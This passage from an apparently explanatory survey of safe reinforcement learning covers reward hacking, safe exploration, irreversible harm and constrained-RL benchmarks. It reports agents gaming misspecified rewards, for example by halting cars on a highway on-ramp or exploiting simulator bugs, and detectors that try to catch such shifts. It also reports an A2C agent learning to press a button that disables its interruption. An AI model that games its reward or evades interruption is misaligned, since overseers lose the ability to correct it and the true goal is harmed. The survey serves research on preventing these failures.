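
The random rewards in those experiments had no meaning, and the algorithm could solve each environment almost exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead wrote nine plausible but faulty rewards and trained neural networks on them in four simulators:

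- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars on a highway. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving.
- In the epidemic simulator, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the COVID-19 restrictions, which have five levels. The population is based on data from Austin, Texas.
- In the blood glucose simulator, the agent sets the insulin dose of a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, using noisy glucose readings from the past four hours.
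- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent sees the screen and flies a plane over a river, where it can shoot enemies.

Some proxies measure the right things but give them the wrong weights. Others substitute a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commute time, or measure the right quantity in only part of the road network. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy, using networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and then measured the true return.

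| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True return fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
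| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true return fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the larger networks switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, a shift Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example is a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy rewards average speed. Agents with smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to brake. But the average commute gets much longer, because the people on the ramp are stuck. Someone who had watched only the smaller agents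 would have had no reason to expect this. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar sudden change in behavior in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A better-optimized agent discovered cartwheeling, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Whether other cases count as reward hacking depends on what one accepts as the true objective. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection might provoke unrest. In the glucose simulator, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because the true objective is the expected cost to a low-income patient, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.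 Many doctors would presumably prefer the larger network's treatment. Both cases show more capable agents pursuing the proxy at the expense of what it omits, but the harm is less obvious than on the ramp.

A weak correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not explain the results either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and it was negative only in the ramp case. In the other cases, agents hacked proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward, although the correlation was usually lower after training than near its start.

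### Could a detector catch the shifts?

A designer who can't measure the true return might still notice that an agent has started to act strangely. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving detectors a trusted policy, which was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. At intervals during a run, each detector compared the trusted policy's action probabilities with those of an unknown policy and treated a large difference as a warning.

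Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Three detectors scored from 45 to 89 percent across five tasks, and each scored below 60 percent on at least one. The detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 89 percent on a highway bottleneck task but 45 percent on the epidemic task. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88 percent on the epidemic task but 57 percent when the proxy measured speed only near the merge.

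A designer would therefore have to know which detector suits a hack before seeing it. The scores are also rough, since each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one of the researchers labelled them all. An agent may also differ from the trusted policy because it is better, rather than because it is hacking the reward.

### Which kinds of capability matter?

Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each in one simulator. Not all the results show the proxy return rising and the true return falling.

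- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true return and then reduced it, while the proxy return kept rising. Larger networks had caused no such fall.
- **Precision of actions.** In the traffic simulator, agents that could control acceleration more finely had a lower true return but about the same proxy return.
- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. The true return fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy return.

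Network size is therefore a poor stand-in for capability in general. It was the only kind of capability tested on all nine proxies, and on four of them increasing it did no harm. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalized it for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

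*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the traffic, epidemic and blood glucose simulators, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the traffic and epidemic simulators. Both papers aim to reduce hacking rather than compare network sizes, so the evidence for sudden shifts still comes largely from the original experiments.

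Some hacks require very little capability, such as those A2C and Rainbow learned on the boat race and the tomato grid. A weak agent can also get stuck in a hack that a stronger one would leave. Pan and colleagues cite agents that looped in the Atari games Kangaroo, Bank Heist and Elevator Action, repeatedly collecting a small reward when they could have earned more by playing on.

Much therefore depends on whether the hack earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour. If it does, as in the on-ramp example, a better optimizer is more likely to find it and stay with it. If it earns less, as in those Atari games or with the Minecraft crafting trick, a better optimizer should eventually give it up. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews theoretical work with the related conclusion that whether strong selection on a proxy backfires depends on how often the proxy's errors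 are extreme, compared with how often the true value is. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores will mostly come from errors.

How often an agent hacks its reward may depend as much on the reward as on the agent. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) examined 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. The hacking rate depended on how frequently the agent received reward and how closely the reward matched the true objective. The study used an automatic detector to count hacking, and about a fifth of the episodes it flagged were false alarms, so small differences between environments may not be meaningful.

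### Looking further ahead

Planning ahead is more directly connected with hacking, because some hacks require several steps that earn no reward themselves. *MONA* (2025) tested this on a grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera, which it can block with other boxes. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, agents could plan further ahead without learning to block it. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that true return fell less in agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

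A long horizon also magnifies errors in a learned simulator, such as the imitation of Doom whose fireballs the agent could make disappear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such errors are subject to much the same theorem as faulty rewards: unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or is trivial, some change of policy looks better in it and is worse in reality. It also gives an exact limit on how large such a reversal can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount factor is γ, and that for every state and action the simulator puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states. With H = 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, rearranging the paper's formula gives a largest possible reversal of

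ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

The simulated and real returns of each policy therefore differ by at most ε points, which limits how far apart two policies' real returns can be if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. With an error of 1 percent and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, the maximum return is 10 and ε is about 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, the maximum return is 100 and ε is almost 50. The same error can therefore shift the return by about 8 percent of its maximum over the short horizon and almost half over the long one. These are worst cases, and most simulators will do better, but they show why an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate simulator.

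### The limit of very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare this agent with a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants.

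Under their assumptions, the proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about the true objective to keep such an agent safe. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, times the number of alternatives needed in case the agent can't reach that one. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

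They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy that, when optimised by some limited amount, does better than the ignorant policy. This fits the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues observed, but it does not tell a designer when to stop optimising.

The argument for catastrophe depends heavily on the assumption that an agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In a racing game, finishing in 60 seconds is worth nearly as much as finishing in 59, so an agent that knows the value of one outcome can estimate the value of many others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical values. They argue that this kind of generalisation would not help much, because a whole group may be as hard to reach as any of its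 members. They leave more realistic kinds to future work.

Results from language models are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found less hacking in stronger coding models, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found more hacking after models underwent reinforcement learning for reasoning.

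## Why does trial and error cause harm, and how is the harm counted?

Even a perfect reward that no agent could hack would not prevent damage during training. To learn, an agent has to take actions whose results it can't yet predict, and the usual methods for choosing those actions don't account for danger. Amodei and colleagues point out that ε-greedy picks exploratory actions at random, while R-max assumes high reward for anything the agent has not tried.

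### A walk along a cliff

Suppose an agent has to walk 20 steps along the edge of a cliff. It already has the best plan, which is to go straight ahead, but it takes a random action 10 percent of the time, and one of its four actions is a step over the edge. At each step, the probability of a fall is

0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025

The probability of surviving the whole walk is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent, so about 400 of 1,000 training walks end in a fall. A better plan would not prevent these falls, because the random actions cause all of them.

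Reducing the random actions to 1 percent would cut the falls to about 49 in 1,000 walks, but the agent would explore much less. Alternatively, it could walk one row further from the edge and step back whenever a random action moved it closer. It would then fall only after two consecutive random steps towards the cliff, which would happen in about 12 of 1,000 walks. This adds two steps to each walk, and the agent explores as much as before.

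### Why Sarsa keeps away from the edge

Whether an agent learns a safer path depends on the algorithm. Sutton and Barto's textbook compares the algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Both agents acted at random 10 percent of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest path, right along the edge, and occasionally fell off. Sarsa learned a longer path further from the edge and earned more reward during training.

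Both algorithms store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

With Q-learning, a fall lowers the estimate for stepping off the edge but not for walking up to it, because the best action at the edge is still to keep walking along it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, which is the fatal one 1 time in 40, so it also lowers its estimates for reaching the edge. Each step along the edge has an expected penalty of 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 points, more than the 2 points lost by moving one row away and back.

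Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the random actions. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of always taking the best action, even though the agent sometimes takes other actions.

Sarsa still has to fall off the cliff to learn that the cliff is there. Sutton and Barto note that if the random actions gradually stop, both algorithms end up on the path along the edge. For the 20-step walk, the detour stops being worthwhile when the agent acts at random less than about 0.4 percent of the time.

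### Whisky, gold and water

Leike and colleagues designed a grid where the same difference decides the outcome. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and 5 points for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking, it acts at random 90 percent of the time, so it moves in its chosen direction only 32.5 percent of the time and in each of the other three directions 22.5 percent of the time. In a long corridor, it would advance about one cell every ten steps. If the gold were five cells away, the agent would need about 50 steps instead of 5, and would lose about 45 points after gaining 5 from the whisky.

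The test does not make sense for A2C, which doesn't explore by ε-greedy, so Leike and colleagues compared two versions of Rainbow. The one with the usual Q-learning update drank the whisky and earned less reward, while the one with Sarsa's update learned to avoid it. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside.

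This contrast would be weaker with Rainbow's usual settings. Rainbow normally learns from several consecutive steps at once, which makes it partly on-policy. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because, with three steps at a time, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

On-policy learning can be less safe than off-policy learning when an agent should accept interruption. On the grid that tests this, entering one tile has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button away from the direct path disables the mechanism. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is off-policy, did not. Q-learning ignores what may interfere with the agent's plan, so the agent takes risks near a cliff but has no reason to evade an interruption.

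On-policy learning did not keep A2C out of the water on the island either, although the environment gave it the number of moves to the nearest water.

An agent could use this number to avoid the water. One move changes the distance by at most one, so any move is safe when the water is at least two moves away. Next to the water, the agent also needs the direction, which the number doesn't give. It would have to work that out by comparing the number with what it sees on the grid.

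### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent that falls off a cliff loses 100 points and starts again. When an agent can't restart, average reward can be misleading. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps.

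The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of only 99 deliveries in its lifetime, for a total of about 8,900 points. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip.

Much of the theory of exploration rules out such permanent losses by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then try any action and still get back to where it was. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) argues that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

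They replace the assumption with a requirement that the agent keep its return possible. Suppose the agent has a home state and someone may recall it at any time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home from wherever it is when recalled) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. With δ = 0.9, the helicopter must have at least a 90 percent chance of landing safely when its operators end the flight.

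The agent has to know which way back to take, not just that one exists. It also cannot simply average over the possibilities. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked. An agent that planned with the average would assume that each attempt has a 50% chance of success and expect to get through after a few tries, even though it will never get out if the door is locked.

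Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they used a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

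| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98 percent | 7,680 |
| 90 percent | 12,660 |
| 70 percent | 35,975 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it explored more under even the strictest version. Even at 98 percent, planning with averages did as badly as having no requirement. The results are for a single area, and the looser settings carry a considerable risk of losing the rover.

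Ray and colleagues call keeping return possible a good rule of thumb for some robots, but object that it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A cooking robot, for instance, could never fry an egg. The rule can also permit harm if the state description leaves something out. If the state contains only the rover's position, the rover could crush a piece of equipment and still count as safe, since it can drive home.

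### Can an agent learn about a danger without visiting it?

The Mars rover could measure a slope from a distance before driving down it. An agent without such information has to visit a danger to learn about it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't know which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess. To prove that an agent will do well, researchers therefore have to assume that it can recover from every error, has some prior knowledge, or can ask for help.

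Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because an action that was useless before might become the best one later. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually take one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns almost the maximum reward forever.

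Under this guarantee, an agent caught in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to demand the guarantee, but it doesn't show that every learning agent will come to harm. For example, an agent that assumes from the start that cliffs are deadly doesn't need to test this by jumping, though it may miss out on rewards in a world where cliffs are harmless.

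A little prior knowledge can help an agent avoid harm that it would otherwise cause through trial and error. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. Similarly, a language model playing the island game has presumably learned from its training text that water can damage a robot.

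*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can, in each situation, either abstain, which earns nothing, or act, which earns at most 1 point but could lose any amount. The agent knows that acting earns points in one familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes only gradually between similar situations. For example, if acting earns 0.5 points in one situation and the reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, acting can't lose points within 5 units. The agent can therefore explore near the familiar situation at limited risk.

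Liaw and Plaut also proved that caution is necessary but sometimes not enough. An algorithm that always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected loss compared with the best choices. But when every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile, so it can only abstain.

### Four measures of harm

Researchers have to define harm before they can count it. They don't care if an Atari agent dies millions of times, so *Trial without Error* (2017) chose its own definition of a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, dying on the first level.

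A program can then record a cost, for example 1 for every step on which something unsafe happens. There are several ways to summarize these costs:

- **Total violations** are the sum of all costs during training.
- **Cost rate** is that sum divided by the number of training steps.
- **Final cost** is the average cost per episode of the policy that training produces.
- **Worst episode** is the highest cost in any single episode.

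The table compares two invented agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, episodes 1–100 | 10 | 60 |
| Cost per episode, episodes 101–500 | 5 | 30 |
| Cost per episode, episodes 501–1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Final cost | 5 | 5 |
| Total violations | 5,500 | 20,500 |
| Cost rate | 0.055 | 0.205 |
| Worst episode | 10 | 60 |

Tests of only the finished policies would show no difference, although agent B did almost four times as much damage during training. That may not matter if all the training took place in a simulator and only the finished policy will control a machine. But if the training took place on the machine, the final cost omits most of the damage. For example, it would omit the whole initial burst of violations that *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes as inevitable with its method,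 which learns without a model of the environment.

Ray and colleagues recommend using cost rate alongside final cost, and insist on counting everything the agent does in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. They rank any agent whose final policy exceeds the cost budget below every agent that stays within it, then compare the agents within budget on return and cost rate.

Researchers can use cost rate to compare training runs of different lengths, but Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can average away early harm. If agent B trained for another 9,000 episodes at a cost of 5 each, its cost rate would drop from 0.205 to about 0.066, close to agent A's, even though its total violations would more than triple.

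Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that cost rate does not distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. Suppose a third agent had a cost of 5 in all but ten of its 1,000 episodes, and a cost of 55 in those ten. It would match agent A on total violations and cost rate, but its worst episode would be more than five times as bad. The cost of the worst episode could be reported too, but it depends on a single episode and can never fall as training continues. Ray and colleagues mention a more stable measure, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

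If one fall would destroy the only robot, the relevant measure is the probability of finishing training without a fall. The agent that stayed one row away from the cliff fell on only about 12 of 1,000 walks, but at that rate the chance of completing all 1,000 safely is less than 1 in 100,000.

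## Can an agent learn within a limit on harm?

An agent can learn to keep its average harm close to a chosen limit, even in fairly complex games. But it usually exceeds the limit for part of training, and may give up much of its reward to get back under it. Because the limit applies to an average, some episodes can be much more harmful than others.

The standard way to state the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function, which gives the cost of each step, to an ordinary Markov decision process, along with a cost budget d that the designer chooses. The agent has to

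maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost and budget.

Ray and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on cost suits safety problems because, beyond some point, reducing the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. They also expect costs to be easier to reuse across tasks than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

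### Two routes and one budget

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Route A earns 30 points at a cost of 60, route B earns 20 points at a cost of 10, and the budget is 25. Always taking A breaks the budget, while always taking B leaves 15 units of it unused. The best policy takes A with a probability p that uses the budget exactly:

60p + 10(1 − p) = 25, so p = 0.3

This policy earns 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23 points on average.

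No fixed penalty per unit of cost reliably produces the best policy. With a penalty of λ points per unit, route A is worth 30 − 60λ points and route B is worth 20 − 10λ. The agent always takes A and incurs a cost of 60 if λ is below 0.2, and always takes B and earns only 20 points if λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, both routes are worth 18 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right mixture to any other.

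Something similar happens in practice. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle while requiring it to stay inside a smaller safe area. With a penalty of 1, it violated this limit heavily. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In one of the Doom tasks in *HASARD*, the agent climbs down a cave and is penalized for damage from falls. The average damage was 399 with a penalty of 0.5 and about 2 with a penalty of 1. None of the four penalties the researchers tried brought the average close to the limit of 50.

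### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method changes the penalty as the agent learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. With the Lagrangian method, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

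The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy, and the program measures their average cost C.
2. The program changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. The program raises λ if C was over the budget and lowers it if C was under, but never below zero.

The third step uses the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose the robot with two routes starts at λ = 0, with α = 0.001, and always takes whichever route is worth more at the moment. At first it takes A, and each update raises λ by 0.035. After six updates λ is 0.21, so the robot switches to B, and each update then lowers λ by 0.015. From then on, λ stays close to 0.2. For the rises and falls to balance, the robot must take A three times for every seven times it takes B, which is the best mixture.

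The value where λ settles also shows how many more points the robot could earn per unit of extra budget. If the designer raised the budget by 10, the robot could take A half the time and earn 25 points instead of 23, a gain of 0.2 points per unit.

A neural network can't switch routes at once. The penalty weight λ keeps rising while the policy is still changing, so the penalty overshoots and the cost swings above and below the budget. The agent also exceeds the budget at the start of training, because the penalty has to grow before it has any effect.

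Starting with a high penalty only partly solves the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 on their simplest robot, it stayed within the limit but could lose much of its return. They also note that the penalty may fall again before the agent discovers a dangerous way to earn reward. Their four-legged robot, trained with λ starting at zero, stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and its measured harm rose sharply, too fast for the updates to λ to control.

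### PID control, trust regions and P3O

The ordinary rule makes λ depend on the accumulated excess over the budget. PID control, a method that engineers use to keep machines at a set speed or temperature, adds two terms:

λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × rate at which the cost is rising

The designer chooses the three constants K, and λ again can't go below zero. Suppose the cost has just fallen from 60 to 30, with a budget of 25. The ordinary rule still raises λ, because the cost is 5 over budget. With PID control, the first term shrinks to a seventh of its earlier size, so the penalty can ease off before the agent becomes too cautious.

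Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes a new penalty at every update. It uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. The estimates become unreliable for larger changes, so CPO searches only the trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. If no policy in this region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

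Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one exact update of this kind can overspend:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here costs are discounted by γ, and δ is the size of the trust region. ε is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. The bound shows why small updates are safer, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the new policy to exceed the cost limit by about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, that is 140, although an agent that incurs at most 1 unit of cost per step can never have a discounted total above 100.

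In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) split each policy update into a step that improves the reward without regard to the limit and a step that moves the policy back within it. Over several control tasks, they report more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 percent more reward than earlier methods.

P3O also increases a penalty while the agent is over budget, but it multiplies the penalty instead of adding to it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) starts the penalty at 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.1 to raise it and by 0.9 to lower it. At that rate, the penalty takes 25 updates to grow tenfold, so it has little effect early in training.

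### Safety Gym and a reversed result

In the original experiments, CPO did better than the Lagrangian method. Simulated robots had to run in circles within a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it earlier in training.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result in Safety Gym. Its 18 environments with costs combine three robots (a simple one that turns and drives, a car, and a four-legged walker), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button, and pushing a box), and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe path. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25.

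The table compares methods built on two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. Each figure is an average over the 18 environments, given as a percentage of the result for PPO with no limit.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 24 | 3 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 33 | 2 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 |

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also omitted the original version's safety margin, which counted predicted future danger as extra cost. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CPO had earlier come close to meeting its limits without it. The Lagrangian method may handle a persistent error better, since λ keeps rising while the measured cost is too high, whereas CPO starts afresh at every update. Joshua Achiam, the lead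 author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote the paper that overturned its result.

Keeping to the budget greatly reduced the return of the Lagrangian methods. With the four-legged robot, they earned at most about 5 percent of the return of PPO without a limit. The robot can learn to walk without a limit, but the methods in this comparison could not teach it to walk safely.

### HASARD: the price rises with difficulty

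HASARD's six first-person tasks include carrying weapons without becoming overloaded, shooting at distant enemies without hurting bystanders, and collecting items on platforms above lava. Harder levels add mechanics such as lights that go out or platforms that move. Each method was trained for 500 million steps with five random seeds.

PID control did best overall, usually staying at or very near the budget while earning more reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method. On the cave task, which had a budget of 50, the limit reduced reward much more at higher levels.

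| Level | No limit: reward | No limit: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 476 | 232 | 44 |
| 2 | 325 | 608 | 162 | 51 |
| 3 | 487 | 894 | 54 | 50 |

On level 1, the cave has a staircase, so the agent can reach the bottom safely and lose only 5 percent of the reward. On level 3, the pillars have random heights and move up and down, and the agent loses 89 percent.

Some of that loss comes from the way the agent learns. In a task about collecting medical supplies and avoiding harmful items, an agent that trained on the hardest level for 300 million steps earned 6.65 points. Another agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn and earned 18.82 points on the hardest one, nearly three times as much, while staying within the same limit on harm.

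### CRAX: eight tasks and eight methods

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in 2026. It runs its physics simulation on a graphics processor, which made a much larger comparison practical. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor. The team estimates that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

In three of the eight tasks, a ball-shaped robot moves around an arena with hazards or boundaries. In the other five, a humanoid must stay below a speed limit or crouch under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker must avoid marked patches, a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, and a robot arm must reach a target past hazards. Each task has three levels. For example, the six-legged robot must keep two feet up on level 1 and four on level 3.

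Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a budget of 25, and they call a result safe if the final policy's average cost is below 25. They also tested three methods not described above. Sauté adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. FOCOPS uses a trust region. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within the budget and reduces the cost when it is not. The last column below gives the largest amount by which each method's average cost exceeded the budget on any task at any level.

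| Method | Safe on level 1 | Safe on level 2 | Safe on level 3 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 25% | 12% | 0% | 1,220 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 393 |
| Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
| PID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 456 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 4 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 7.5 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 11 |

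Subtracting the cost from the reward worked on most easy tasks but few hard ones. A fixed penalty large enough at one level can be too small at the next, where the agent meets more hazards.

The percentages make some methods look worse than they are. PID control failed half the tasks on level 2, but its costs on those tasks were between 25.2 and 26.5, only slightly over the budget. With simple subtraction, the costs that exceeded the budget ranged from about 34 to 418.

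They can also make a method look better than it is, because an agent that does nothing useful may count as safe. On the hardest level for the six-legged robot, every method that met the budget earned 0.1 points or less. The Lagrangian method was the most reliably safe, but it earned the most reward among the safe methods on only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, both on level 1. P3O earned the most on 8 and FOCOPS on 6. On the hardest level of the block-pushing task, the Lagrangian method earned 5.8 points and FOCOPS earned 40.8, both within the budget.

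### How far can these rankings be trusted?

The differences in reward depend heavily on settings unrelated to safety. PPO has a clip setting, which restricts how much one update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest block-pushing level, the Lagrangian method's reward rose from 25 to 81, compared with 50 for FOCOPS in the same set of tests. The Lagrangian method's cost stayed at about 25. These results therefore support the finding that it keeps to its limit much more strongly than the finding that it earns little reward.

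Random variation between runs is another problem. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest levels and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for the final scores. With two seeds, the margin of error averaged about 90 percent of the score. It fell to 40 percent with three seeds and 22 percent with five, then shrank only slowly with more. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still around 30 percent with 20 seeds, because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

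A few runs can also agree by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. Five seeds therefore seem a sensible minimum, and hard tasks need more when methods have similar results. Safety Gym used three seeds per environment, so small differences between methods in a single environment mean little. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is more convincing because it is large and is averaged over 18 environments.

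### Agents that end safe but overspend on the way

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four methods exceeded the cost budget during training on level 1. They averaged the excess over all of training, then divided it by the budget. Episodes under the budget count as zero, so they can't offset episodes that exceed it. With a budget of 25, agent A from the invented comparison of harm measures would score 0 and agent B would score 0.22, although both finish with the same cost.

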